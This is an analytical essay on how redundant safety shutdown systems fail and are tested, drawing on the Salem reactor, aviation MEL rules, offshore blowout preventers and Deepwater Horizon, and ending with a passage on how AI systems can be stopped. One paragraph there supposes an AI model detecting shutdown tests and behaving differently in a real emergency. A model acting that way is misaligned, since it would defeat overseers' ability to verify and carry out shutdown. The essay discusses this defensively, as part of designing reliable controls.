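The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had two automatic shutdown breakers in series. The power that held the control rods out of the core ran through both, so the rods would drop if either breaker opened. This 1-out-of-2 arrangement failed twice in four days. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, no US commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

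On 22 February, with the reactor at 20 percent power, low water in a steam generator triggered the automatic signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators were already reacting to other problems and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Staff reviewing the event checked the order of events in the computer log but not the time between them. They wrongly concluded that the automatic system had worked, and restarted the plant.

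On 25 February, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and operators tripped the reactor after about 25 seconds. No one realised until the next day that the breakers had also failed on the 22nd. That June, the NRC wrote to Senator Joseph Biden that the reactor had run for three days while its protection system "could not be considered operable". The low power made both events mild. According to the letter, if a reactor of this type lost all its main feedwater at full power, operators would have about a minute and a half to shut it down before the pressure could begin to threaten the valves needed for emergency cooling.

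The manual trip worked because each breaker contained two devices that could open it. The automatic signal reached only the undervoltage attachment, which opens the breaker when its coil loses power. The manual switch also energised a separate device, the shunt trip. A latch in the undervoltage attachment had stuck in both breakers. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), written for the NRC's commissioners, lists wear, dirt and poor lubrication among several cumulative causes, and reports that the breakers had had no preventive maintenance programme since installation.

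Earlier failures had given warning, but each involved only one breaker. At Salem 2, the neighbouring reactor, a breaker failed during a test in August 1982, and one failed on a real demand in January 1983. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the attachments at Salem 1, and both breakers there worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) names four other plants where one breaker of a pair had failed in a similar way. The other breaker was unaffected each time, so none of these plants lost its automatic shutdown. Each failure was evidence of a weakness that the other breaker might share, although somebody counting paths could have taken the outcome as proof that redundancy worked.

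*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an NRC analysis of both Salem events, uses a model in which one breaker has a 0.0015 chance of failing and the second has a 0.19 chance of failing once the first has. The chance that both fail is therefore about 0.0003, more than a hundred times what it would be if the breakers failed independently. The 0.19 is also nearly double the top of Lundteigen's typical range for b.

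After Salem, the NRC required operators of this type of reactor to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well and to test the two devices independently, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*. NRC staff also supported adding a different means of cutting power to the rods because of possible common-cause failure.

William Kerr, who chaired an NRC advisory subcommittee, questioned how a different shutdown system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. According to the NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983), the staff replied that it addressed one aspect of the problem and that other programmes would address the rest. Kerr had a point, because neglect can also disable devices that work differently. But the shunt trips were in the same neglected breakers and worked both times. This is some evidence, though from only two events,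 that a different mechanism helps.

### A number or a yes-or-no test

The NRC's operability test concerns whether particular equipment can do its job now. A probability of failure on demand describes how often equipment of that kind would fail over many years. That probability assumes a demand has occurred, so using it doesn't conflict with the NRC's rule against arguing that an accident is unlikely.

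The main advantage of using a probability is that it captures gradual losses. If an owner tests a single path every two years instead of every year, its failure probability doubles to almost 0.009. No part has broken, so a yes-or-no test would probably give the same answer as before. Similarly, the word "operable" does not show that a redundant pair becomes ten times likelier to fail when it loses one path.

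But an average can look acceptable despite a known fault. Suppose a control doesn't work at all for three days a year, as Salem's automatic trip didn't between the two events, and works perfectly otherwise. Its average failure probability is about 0.008, still in the SIL 2 band. An owner who looked only at the average could keep running through those three days, while an owner using a yes-or-no test would have to call the control inoperable. The yes-or-no test is therefore better for a known fault that disables the whole control. The probability is more useful for choosing a design or a test interval, and for judging how much protection remains after one path fails.

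NRC staff told Kerr's subcommittee that they would not judge a plant's trip system by a reliability number. That was reasonable given the quality of the data. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook used in the Norwegian oil industry, uses calculated figures to compare designs and follow trends, not as true values. The handbook warns that uncritical use can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic results.

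The common-cause share, b, is especially uncertain because such failures are rare and estimates depend heavily on judgment. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist, adapted from a machinery standard, that awards points for precautions such as separate cables and different technologies. A score of 85 gives a b of 2 percent, and a score of 86 gives 1 percent. For the redundant pair in the example, that one point would lower the result from 0.00011 to 0.00007, moving it from SIL 3 to SIL 4. Under the minimum fault tolerance in PR electronics' summary, the pair would still not qualify for SIL 4, which is a good reason to use a simple count alongside the probability.

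Failure-rate data are weakest for software. A bug causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, until somebody changes the program; it doesn't develop at random through wear. Repeating the same proof test each year won't reveal a bug that the test never triggers. Two paths running the same program also share all its bugs. For those faults, b is effectively 100 percent and the second path adds no protection, even though counting the paths would still give a hardware fault tolerance of 1.

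Operating records can help somewhat. Lundteigen notes that engineers often include design faults and human errors in failure rates based on field experience, because people repair the immediate damage without removing the cause, and the failures recur. She expects these faults to contribute most to the real rate, although manufacturers' figures leave them out. So a long record of successful shutdowns is useful evidence about a program that hasn't changed and still faces the same kinds of demand. After a major update, much of that record may no longer apply. This makes a calculated probability much weaker evidence for a control made mostly of software, as many AI shutdown controls are likely to be, than for a valve or a breaker.

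## How long may operation continue with a path out of service?

A path counts as inoperable as soon as someone finds that it can't do its job. Stopping the plant every time this happens would be very costly, so regulators often let operation continue for a fixed period while staff repair the path. This period, called the allowed outage time, ranges from 120 days for some aircraft equipment to zero for part of the control system on an undersea oil well.

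### Reactors: a deadline for each missing train

*Technical specifications*, a section of the US federal regulations, calls the minimum equipment requirements in a reactor licence "limiting conditions for operation". If a reactor doesn't meet one of them, the owner often has a fixed time to repair the equipment before having to shut the reactor down.

In its 1980 letter on the word "operable", the NRC called the time allowed for repairs "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". For a few days, the plant may run even though one more failure could remove a safety function. The model licence text sent with the letter gives an owner 72 hours to repair one of two emergency diesel generators. It gives 24 hours if both connections to the outside grid, the plant's normal power supply, are out of service, provided that both diesel generators are operable.

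An owner who loses both trains of a safety system may get no repair period. The letter's example is containment spray, which cools the building around the reactor after an accident. If both trains are inoperable, the owner must follow a general shutdown schedule. Under the current schedule in the NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model technical specifications for one common type of reactor, the owner must begin shutting down within one hour, stop the chain reaction within seven, and reach cold shutdown within 37. The 1980 version allowed only one hour to stop the chain reaction but the same 37 hours to reach cold shutdown.

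The time limit for an inoperable control rod is also very short. The owner has one hour to confirm that the reactor would still have enough shutdown margin, or to start adding neutron-absorbing boron, and must stop the reactor within six hours. This applies even though the margin calculation normally assumes that the most effective rod has stuck outside the core. One plausible reason is that a stuck rod may have a fault that other rods share, as the breakers at Salem did. If a single rod is only out of line with its group, the reactor can keep running at 75 percent power or less, provided that the margin is adequate and a new safety analysis within five days supports continued operation.

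### Longer limits and enforcement discretion

According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), allowed outage times are based partly on engineering judgment and typical repair times, and some are also based on calculated risk. When an owner asks for extra time, the NRC estimates the added risk as about (F1 − F0) × t, where F0 is the expected number of core-damage accidents per year with everything working, F1 is the number with the broken equipment out of service, and t is the number of years the plant runs in that condition.

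Suppose F0 is 2 in 100,000 and F1 is 10 in 100,000. Running for three days then adds a risk of about 0.7 in a million, and seven days adds about 1.5 in a million. Owners can use risk calculations to justify longer limits. For one family of reactors, the NRC prepared a model licence change that extends the limit for a single containment spray train from 72 hours to seven days. In June 2026 the agency invited comments on a request for more flexible repair times at Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Considers Flexible Repair Timeline for Reactor* (2026).

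The formula also helps in choosing between running and shutting down. Suppose a shutdown and restart would add a risk of 0.5 in a million. In the example, continued operation adds that much in about 55 hours, so it is safer to keep running if the repair takes 30 hours and to shut down immediately if it takes 100. A fixed 72-hour limit can be worse than either choice, because an owner may start the 100-hour repair, run for 72 hours, and then have to shut down anyway.

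An owner who runs out of time can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the limit for a short period. The NRC considers a reactor safest when it is at power or fully shut down, and regards moving between the two as a source of risk. To get a notice, the owner must show that, with compensatory measures in place, running longer would not significantly increase the radiological risk. The owner also qualifies only if it could not reasonably have avoided the problem and cannot solve it through an emergency licence amendment. Routine maintenance doesn't normally qualify, and an owner who sees equipment deteriorating can't just plan to request discretion once it breaks.

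Owners seem to use this option rarely. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists two notices for 2025, and the US has more than 90 operating reactors.

### Aircraft that may fly with broken equipment

By default, everything that affects an airliner's airworthiness must work before takeoff. The main exception is the minimum equipment list, which names items that may be broken during a flight. Each airline writes its own list, usually from a master list for the aircraft type, and may make it stricter than the master list but not looser. Wings and engines aren't listed because the aircraft always needs them.

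The list puts each item in a repair category. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), gives these limits:

- **Category A:** the time stated for that item, which may be a number of days, flights or hours.
- **Category B:** three consecutive days.
- **Category C:** 10 consecutive days.
- **Category D:** 120 consecutive days.

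The day of discovery doesn't count for categories B to D. If a crew records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until midnight at the end of 29 January to repair it.

For each item, the list also gives the number installed and the number needed for departure, which makes it a kind of "k out of n" rule. The list often adds conditions. An aircraft with a broken landing light might be allowed to fly only by day, one with broken de-icing equipment might have to avoid icing conditions, and one with failed distance-measuring equipment might have to stay below about 24,000 feet.

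Many of these conditions remove the need for the missing equipment. An airline that keeps an aircraft out of ice doesn't need a substitute for its de-icing equipment. Reactor owners can rarely do this, because they can't control when a pipe breaks or the grid fails.

Before adding an item to the master list, the FAA considers what the next most critical failure would do and how much extra work the crew would have. It also warns airlines that permitted faults can affect one another. Losing two items together may be dangerous even if the list permits losing either one alone.

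An airline with the right authorisation can extend a category B or C limit once, by no more than the original period, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. A three-day limit can therefore become six days without prior approval. The FAA can withdraw this privilege if an airline abuses it. Any further extension, or any extension of a category A or D limit, needs the FAA's agreement.

The list applies only until takeoff. If something fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and emergency checklists, and the airline must deal with the fault before the next takeoff. Airlines therefore have a natural stopping point, often several times a day, while a reactor may run for months without one.

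### Offshore wells: one failed pod stops the work

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil or gas well. Some of these valves, called shear rams, can cut through the drill pipe. On a subsea preventer, control pods receive commands from the rig and direct hydraulic fluid to the valves. US regulations (eCFR) require this type of preventer to have "an operable redundant pod control system". If one pod fails, the other may still operate the preventer.

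The operator still has no allowed outage time. If a pod or control station doesn't function properly, another regulation in the eCFR requires the operator to "suspend operations until that station or pod is operable". The operator must also report the problem. The redundancy is meant to protect the well during an emergency, and the operator can't use it to keep drilling during a repair.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the US offshore regulator, confirms this reading in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The operator must stop work if the failure of even a secondary component makes a pod non-functional. BSEE decides case by case whether the operator must also raise the preventer from the seabed. Before repairing the preventer, the operator must put the well in a safe condition, for example by setting a cement plug. An independent third party must then document the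 repair, and BSEE must approve the restart.

Operators also face a suspension if equipment they installed beyond what the rules require fails a test. They must submit an independent report confirming that the preventer is still fit for use, and wait for approval. Companies asked BSEE to agree in advance on conditions for continuing with a failed extra component, an arrangement much like a minimum equipment list. BSEE refused and said it would consider each request when the component failed.

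This policy lets BSEE examine the actual fault, but it may also discourage operators from installing spares, because a rig without a spare can't lose time to the spare's failure. To avoid this problem, operators may label certain rams as having no current use and leave them untested until they need them.

The rules are more flexible when stopping to do a test could be dangerous. For instance, if fluid is entering the well or the drill pipe is stuck, the operator may postpone a preventer test until the crew first pulls the pipe out of the hole. BSEE also lets operators define what counts as a serious loss of real-time monitoring, though it would typically expect them to act after 24 hours. Losing the monitoring makes trouble harder to notice but, unlike losing a pod, doesn't remove a means of closing the well.

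### Process plants and buildings: time in exchange for a substitute

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard that builds on IEC 61508, lets a plant keep running with a shutdown device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. The standard has no universal time limit. Each plant sets its own maximum repair time and uses it in its reliability calculations.

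A long outage can look acceptable when judged by average failure probability. The redundant pair from the earlier example fails on about 0.00046 of demands, or 0.0044 when one path is bypassed for planned maintenance. The plant could leave that path bypassed for about 50 days a year and still keep the yearly average below 0.001, the upper limit for SIL 3.

A sensible rule would allow much less time if staff bypass the path because a test has revealed a dangerous fault, until somebody has checked the other path. After such a fault, there is about a 10 percent chance that the same cause has disabled the other path, and the plant would use up the same allowance in about two days. A single limit would be either too strict for maintenance or too loose for faults.

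The best-known rule for buildings concerns sprinklers. Under NFPA 25, the US National Fire Protection Association's standard for maintaining them, if a system is out of service for more than 10 hours in a 24-hour period, the owner must evacuate the affected area, post a fire watch, arrange a temporary water supply, or control fuel and sources of ignition. Local fire codes may require action sooner.

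A fire watch is a person who patrols the building for fire and raises the alarm. The patrol can partly replace a sprinkler system, because people may escape sooner and firefighters may arrive earlier, but it doesn't put water on the fire. Evacuation protects the occupants even if nobody stops the fire. Which of these is adequate depends on whether the safety function is to protect the people or the building.

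### What sets the time

The main limits are very different:

| What is out of service | Time allowed | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| One of two emergency diesel generators at a reactor | 72 hours in the 1980 model text | Repair it or shut down |
| Both containment spray trains at a reactor, in the 1980 example | No repair period | Follow the general shutdown schedule |
| A reactor control rod | No repair period | Stop the reactor within six hours |
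| An item on an airliner's minimum equipment list | 3, 10 or 120 days, or a time stated for the item | Meet any conditions and repair it |
| One control pod on a subsea blowout preventer | None | Suspend operations |
| A process-plant shutdown device in bypass | Set by the plant | Use adequate compensating measures |
| A building's sprinklers | 10 hours in any 24 | Evacuate, post a fire watch or use another approved substitute |

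The risk of stopping probably explains part of these differences. A drilling crew can often pause with the well under control, while a reactor has to change state to shut down and the grid loses its output. Severity of harm alone can't explain the differences, because a reactor accident could be at least as bad as a blowout, yet a reactor owner gets three days to repair a generator and a driller gets no time to repair a pod.

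The time limit also depends on how many paths remain. The current NRC specifications cover snubbers, which restrain pipes during a sudden shock. The owner has 72 hours to fix failed snubbers if they affect only one train of a system with several, and 12 hours if they affect more than one. For barriers that protect equipment from hazards, the limit can be 30 days, provided that at least one train is operable and its own barriers work.

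Repair time is a weaker reason to allow continued operation. Regulators have to consider it, because a limit shorter than any realistic repair would force a shutdown. But a difficult repair doesn't make the plant safer in the meantime. If a part takes three weeks to arrive, the owner needs a substitute or a shutdown more than a three-week allowance. If the substitute is a person, the NRC's conditions for manual action are relevant. A single correction period, such as the 30 days in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, can't reflect all these differences by itself.

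### Do time limits become permission to run degraded?

Owners can come to treat a time limit as time they are entitled to use. Limiting each outage doesn't limit the total, so an owner who takes the same train out for 70 hours every month would always meet a 72-hour limit, but the train would be unavailable for 35 days a year. Regulators clearly expect some operators to be tempted to put off repairs. The FAA says the minimum equipment list isn't meant to allow indefinite operation with equipment out of service, and it expects supervisors to review the number of postponed repairs on each aircraft and the reasons for any delay. These precautions don't show how often airlines or reactor owners misuse the time they are allowed.

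Limits can also loosen over the years, as the longer allowance for containment spray shows. Regulators can extend enforcement discretion from single cases to whole classes of violation. In July 2026, *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001* (Groom, 2026) gave NRC staff guidance on not citing certain violations involving circuit-interruption devices. Both decisions may be sound, and two examples don't establish a trend. But someone who checks only whether an owner has met the current limit wouldn't notice that it had become easier to meet.

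The case for keeping time limits is that a rule allowing no time out of service can make a plant less safe, by forcing unnecessary shutdowns and leaving faults hidden. The NRC lets owners use allowed outage time for tests that put equipment out of service. It reasons that a test usually takes a small fraction of the time allowed, and that the added confidence more than compensates for the risk. If every such test required a shutdown, owners would have a strong reason to test less often.

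Planned outages for testing can improve protection, but only up to a point. In the earlier single-path example, suppose each test disables the path for two hours while the plant keeps running. With one test a year, the path is unavailable on about 0.46 percent of demands, mostly because of hidden faults. Testing every 12 weeks cuts this to about 0.2 percent, but testing every week raises it to about 1.2 percent because the tests themselves cause most of the unavailability.

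The hidden-fault argument justifies short outages for testing and prompt repair but not repeated long ones, so the objection about total outage time still applies. A yearly cap on each path's total time out of service, in addition to the limit on each outage, would address this objection without forcing a shutdown for every test.

Neither limit helps if the owner wrongly judges the path operable, because the repair deadline then never starts. *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes a case at Oconee in which NRC inspectors found that the owner's first answer about a problem at one reactor was wrong and that the same problem affected the site's other two reactors.

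## What evidence shows that a control would work when needed?

An idle control shows few signs that it has failed. Emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines, for example, can stay open for months while oil or gas flows through them, and a valve that has rusted in place looks the same as one that would close. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that built-in diagnostics can hardly ever reveal a fault in such a valve while it is open.

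### How hidden faults come to light

Self-diagnosis works better for electronics. A broken sensor wire, for example, changes a signal, so the equipment can raise an alarm within seconds. Proof tests are meant to find the faults that self-diagnosis can't detect. Any fault the tests also miss will show up when the control is needed, which is too late to repair it.

Goff (2016), in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, studied about seven years of these failures in British waters. Tests revealed roughly two-thirds of them, and in the remaining third the valve failed when it was actually needed. Goff counts 68 failures in an estimated 5,500 tests, or 1.2 percent, against an industry standard of 1 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because the survey covered only 117 of the 179 incidents on record and reporting was sparse before mid-2009. In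 Norwegian waters, similar valves failed an average of 2 percent of their tests between 2002 and 2013.

### Nuclear rules for tests

The NRC prefers plant owners to test equipment in the configuration and conditions in which it would have to work. If that would be unsafe, they may test it another way, but they must then set the pass mark by extrapolating to real conditions. For example, a pump tested at low pressure needs a pass mark worked out for low pressure.

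A test that differs from real use can miss the fault it is meant to find. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians checked a high-level alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The manufacturer's method was to raise the liquid level. Using the rod concealed a defect in the float, and the alarm did not sound in 2005 when the equipment overfilled before an explosion, according to *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

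If a test disables nuclear safety equipment, the owner must declare the equipment inoperable during the test. Afterwards, staff should verify that they have restored at least the parts they altered. Mistakes are easy to make at this step, as the padlocked valves at Cooper show. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a diesel generator may count as "available" in some records after maintenance, but the owner can't call it operable until it has passed its required test.

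When equipment fails a test, the NRC expects the owner to find and correct the cause before testing again. A pass obtained by repeating the test is not evidence of operability. A valve that sticks half the time has a 94 percent chance of passing at least once in four attempts, but operators may get only one attempt in an emergency. The first attempts may also loosen the valve, so it may be in better condition when it passes than it would be in an emergency.

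In 2006 and 2007, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found offshore valves that had failed their first test, passed after repeated attempts, and then stayed in normal use without any review (HSE, *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves*). Goff later found that companies had returned 29 failed valves to service, over a quarter of those studied, after only working them back and forth or lubricating them.

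When a test is missed, the owner has no new evidence of whether the equipment works. Under the usual rule, quoted in the NRC's *Applicability of SR 3.0.3 to SRs that Have Never Been Performed* (2009), the owner has 24 hours or one full test interval from discovering the missed test, whichever is longer, before the equipment must count as failing its licence condition. The owner must evaluate the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. If the late test fails, the grace period ends immediately, according to matching wording in the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014* for a spent-fuel storage cask.

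This rule used to be much stricter. NRC staff chose 24 hours in 1987, after weighing the time needed to plan and run a test against the safety significance of the delay. The older wording allowed 24 hours or one test interval, whichever was *less*. The NRC changed "less" to "greater" at the Braidwood plant in Illinois after a request in November 2001, so an owner who misses a yearly test there may now have up to a year to do it. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, plants have also been able since 2009 to adopt a programme that lets them set their own test frequencies by an approved method.

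The longer grace period is defensible for equipment with a good record, since most late tests will presumably pass and a forced shutdown has its own risks. It is much harder to defend for equipment that nobody has ever tested, which has no earlier pass to rely on. The NRC allows the grace period for untested equipment only in certain circumstances, and only at plants that have adopted a later version of the rule.

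### Tests that find only some faults

The earlier formulas assumed that a proof test finds every fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, say this ideal is often unrealistic. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, some parts can't be tested normally while the plant is running, and some tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable material. Other test methods can't reveal every kind of fault.

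Let c be the share of hidden dangerous faults that a test can find, and M the time until staff replace or fully overhaul the equipment. The faults that a test can find arise at a rate of cL and stay hidden for T/2 on average. The rest arise at a rate of (1 − c)L and stay hidden for M/2 on average. For a single path, Rausand and Lundteigen add the two contributions:

**Average probability of failure on demand ≈ cLT/2 + (1 − c)LM/2**

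With the earlier values of L (0.000001 per hour) and T (8,760 hours, or one year), an M of 87,600 hours (ten years) and a c of 70 percent give 0.003 + 0.013, or about 0.016. A perfect test would give 0.0044. The path therefore fails on about 1 demand in 60 instead of 1 in 230, and drops from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

A value of 70 percent is not especially pessimistic, since Valve Magazine (2017) gives it as typical for a test that confirms only that a valve can move through its full stroke. The magazine adds that the value may be much lower if the valve must also seal tightly. *Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg*, a trade article, gives ranges of 50 to 95 percent for valves, 85 to 95 percent for pressure sensors and 95 to 99 percent for logic units.

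Running the same test more often barely helps. In the example, monthly tests would lower the path's average failure probability only from 0.016 to 0.013, while a yearly test that found 90 percent of faults would lower it to 0.008. The average also obscures a steady rise, from about 0.004 in the first year to 0.028 in the tenth. The probability can rise this way even if the path passes every yearly test.

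HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds a check that multiplies the expected number of demands per year by the longest time, in years, that any part goes untested. The result should be far below 1. If demands and overhauls each come every ten years, the result is 1, so an emergency could easily expose a hidden fault before the overhaul does.

### The Deepwater Horizon's control pods

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig's blowout preventer had an automatic emergency system, called a deadman, for when the crew could no longer act. If the preventer lost electric power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, the deadman was supposed to close the blind shear ram, which cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. Either of two control pods, one blue and one yellow,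 could trigger the deadman.

Both pods had faults. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. The Chemical Safety Board believes these wiring faults falsely indicated that power and communications from the rig had failed. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery while it monitored the hydraulic pressure, and the battery went flat before the accident.

In the yellow pod, a valve that had to open before the ram could close had two coils, each able to open it alone. Someone had wired the valve so that the coils' magnetic fields cancelled out when both had power, and the deadman powered both at once. The valve should therefore have stayed shut, but a 9-volt battery serving one of the coils was probably flat too. If the Board is right, the pod worked only because this second fault let the other coil open the valve unopposed.

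Testing had not caught these faults. Neither US rules nor industry practice required anyone to test the deadman, although consultants had warned the offshore regulator in 2003 that a fault in such a system would go unnoticed until the system failed when needed. The rules did require weekly tests of the ram, but crews could comply by using a low-pressure command that didn't involve the miswired valve. Transocean, the rig's owner, had a procedure for rebuilt valves that included powering both coils together. That step would have exposed the miswiring, but the Board found no record that anyone had done it.

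Ordinary use was not a reliable check either. A second valve in the yellow pod had the same wiring mistake. It controlled equipment used in normal drilling, but the Board found no mention of problems with that equipment in the rig's daily reports.

After the accident, the regulator began to require deadman tests. A new industry standard required crews to cut the power and hydraulic supply and check that the emergency sequence ran. The Board objected in 2014 that this could still miss the same faults. The two pods have two electronic modules each, and the sequence runs if any one of the four works, so the test could pass with three modules dead. The manufacturer's factory test avoids this by testing each module separately. It also cuts the power and the hydraulics one at a time, in both orders, which would have revealed the blue pod's wiring fault because the deadman would have fired too early.

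A successful test of a whole redundant system shows only that at least one path works. Testing the smallest parts separately isn't enough either. Each coil in the yellow pod's valve worked by itself, and the fault appeared only when both had power. Testers need to isolate each redundant path and operate everything within it as a real demand would.

Investigators disagree about what the pods did on the night of 20 April. BP concluded that the faults in both pods very likely prevented the deadman from working, according to a summary by the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy (2010). Transocean argued that the deadman had fired and that the blue pod's battery went flat afterwards. The Board also thinks the deadman fired, but through the yellow pod. It says the drill pipe had buckled off-centre, so the ram closed only partway and punctured the pipe without sealing the well. An underwater vehicle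 triggered the ram by another route on 22 April, and video of this doesn't settle whether the ram had already moved two days earlier.

When engineers first examined the pods, they thought a switch on the test equipment controlled whether one coil or both received power. Later work showed that they had the switch's settings reversed. Because of this mistake, some reports had concluded that the miswired valve opened with both coils powered, but it had done so in only one case.

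The Board's account of the yellow pod seems the best supported, because it uses the later results and explains an otherwise odd pattern. When engineers triggered the recovered pod's deadman three times, the ram closed late in the first test and promptly in the other two. The Board attributes this to the weak 9-volt battery dying during the first test. The Board still has to infer that the same battery was already too weak in the cold water on the night of the accident, and its account doesn't rule out every alternative.

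### How much a run of successes proves

If a control fails on a fraction p of demands, and each test is an independent trial under realistic conditions, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often use the 95 percent upper bound on p, which is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

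To show with 95 percent confidence that a control fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, a tester needs about 300 tests without a failure, which takes 25 years at one test a month. Showing fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests. Ten tests without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 26 percent. In a long series of n tests, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure probability from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs roughly 470 tests to support the 1-in-100 claim. Leaving out a failed test because the control passed on a second try therefore makes the evidence look considerably stronger than it is.

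Owners of ordinary equipment get around this by pooling test results. Goff's offshore valves underwent 5,500 tests between them, far more than any single valve ever will. The pooled failure rate describes an average valve, though, and Goff found that smaller valves tended to fail more often. A valve that fails 1.2 percent of its tests has about an 84 percent chance of passing all 14 tests in seven years, so a clean record does little to distinguish a good valve from a mediocre one.

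The calculation is not valid when tests affect one another. The yellow pod passed three deadman tests, but the first drained the battery that would have kept the valve shut, which made the next two passes almost certain. The three passes therefore can't be counted as independent successes.

Software causes a similar problem. Running an unchanged program 300 times under identical conditions may provide little more evidence than a single run, and tests passed before an update may not count as evidence for the new version. A developer that updates its shutdown software every week would need to run more than 40 relevant tests a day to reach 300 before the next update.

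Unlike a valve, an AI model might be able to tell a test from an emergency, for example by the timing of a command or the account that sent it. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, 300 passes put an upper limit on the control's failure rate in tests, but not in a real shutdown. More tests of the same kind won't fix this, so the tester has to make tests and real commands indistinguishable to the model or rely on a shutdown path that the model can't influence. Staff who know about a drill in advance may also respond faster than they would on an ordinary night.

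### What full tests cost, and what can replace them

Fully closing a shutdown valve often means stopping the plant, and some tests damage the equipment. Cutting pipe can harm a blind shear ram, so crews normally test it with no pipe in the way and rely on the manufacturer's data to judge what it can cut. The Deepwater Horizon's ram did cut a larger size of pipe in June 2003, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance. The Board rightly says this didn't establish reliability, since a single success rules out only failure probabilities above 95 percent.

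Partial tests avoid some of these drawbacks. In a partial stroke test, staff or an automatic device move a valve perhaps 15 percent of the way, which shows whether it is stuck without disturbing the process. HSE illustrates the effect with a valve that has 0.016 dangerous faults a year, a full test every four years and an average failure probability of 0.032. Adding partial tests every three months that can find just over half of the faults reduces this probability to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would reduce it only to 0.014.

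Rausand and Lundteigen note that owners can use partial tests either to improve safety or to save money by running full tests less often. In HSE's example, an owner could extend the full-test interval from four years to almost nine and still have an average of 0.032. This is risky because it depends heavily on an estimate of which faults the partial test finds. If the partial test finds only solenoid faults and misses a sticking valve, the true average is about 0.049. Keeping the full-test interval unchanged is safer, because a poor estimate then reduces the improvement without making the control worse.

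Drills can test how people respond, which equipment tests usually leave out. A Norwegian offshore guideline sets a minimum of SIL 2 for some functions of a blowout preventer, but its calculation starts after someone has pushed the button. The Board says it is difficult to expect a failure rate below 1 in 100 when the human response is included. A drill can show whether staff notice the danger, have the authority to act and can find the right control. A drill that stops before anyone operates the control provides no evidence about the equipment.

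Simulation is most useful for conditions that nobody would create on purpose. Modelling after the Macondo accident showed that the blowout preventer couldn't have cut off-centre pipe, which no routine test would have revealed. But a simulation covers only what its designers think to include. For example, the Board says earlier investigators had not recognised how pressure differences probably buckled the pipe.

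Owners can also learn more from tests they already run. Goff recommends recording measurements such as a valve's closing time and leakage, not just whether it passed. Suppose a valve must close within 60 seconds and takes 35, 43 and 52 seconds in successive tests. It passes each time, but its closing time is rising and it may fail the next test. A pass-or-fail record would not show this trend.

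## By what paths can an AI system be stopped, and how can each fail?

A large AI service runs on many machines, often belonging to several companies. The developer copies the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to chips in many data centres. Each running copy can answer requests (inference) without the others. A gateway checks each customer's account and forwards the request to a copy with spare capacity. A job scheduler decides which chips run which copies and replaces any copy that crashes.

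An agent is a program that repeatedly sends a model the current state of a task, gets back a next step, and carries it out with tools such as a browser or a payment system. It needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to use those tools. Suppose a retailer has an agent that pays invoices. The agent may run on the retailer's computers and use a model owned by an AI developer, while the model runs in a cloud company's data centre and the money moves through a bank. Each of these four companies can stop only part of the activity.

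The November 2026 piece by Feldgoise and colleagues, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible stops into "intervention levels", which range from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. Each level allows both narrow and blunt actions. For example, an intervention owner might block one network address or cut the connections between many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

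Blunt actions disrupt more people, so CSET suggests that anyone about to order a stop ask four questions. Where is the incident coming from? What is the least disruptive action or combination of actions that would halt it? Who controls that action, and how can officials reach them? How will anyone check that it worked?

### Five ways to stop a system

The speeds in this table are rough. They assume that somebody has already decided to act and has the necessary tools.

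| Path | Who can act | What it stops | What may keep running | Speed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account, or all access | The developer, or a company reselling the model | New requests from those users | The model, other accounts and internal uses | Seconds to minutes | The gateway and accurate account records |
| Stop inference jobs | The developer or cloud company | Output from the stopped copies | The agent's program, and copies under another scheduler | Minutes | The scheduler and a complete list of copies |
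| Revoke an agent's credentials | The agent's operator, or the service that accepts them | Use of the tools they unlock | The agent, the model and any sessions already open | Seconds to hours | The login service and a complete list of credentials |
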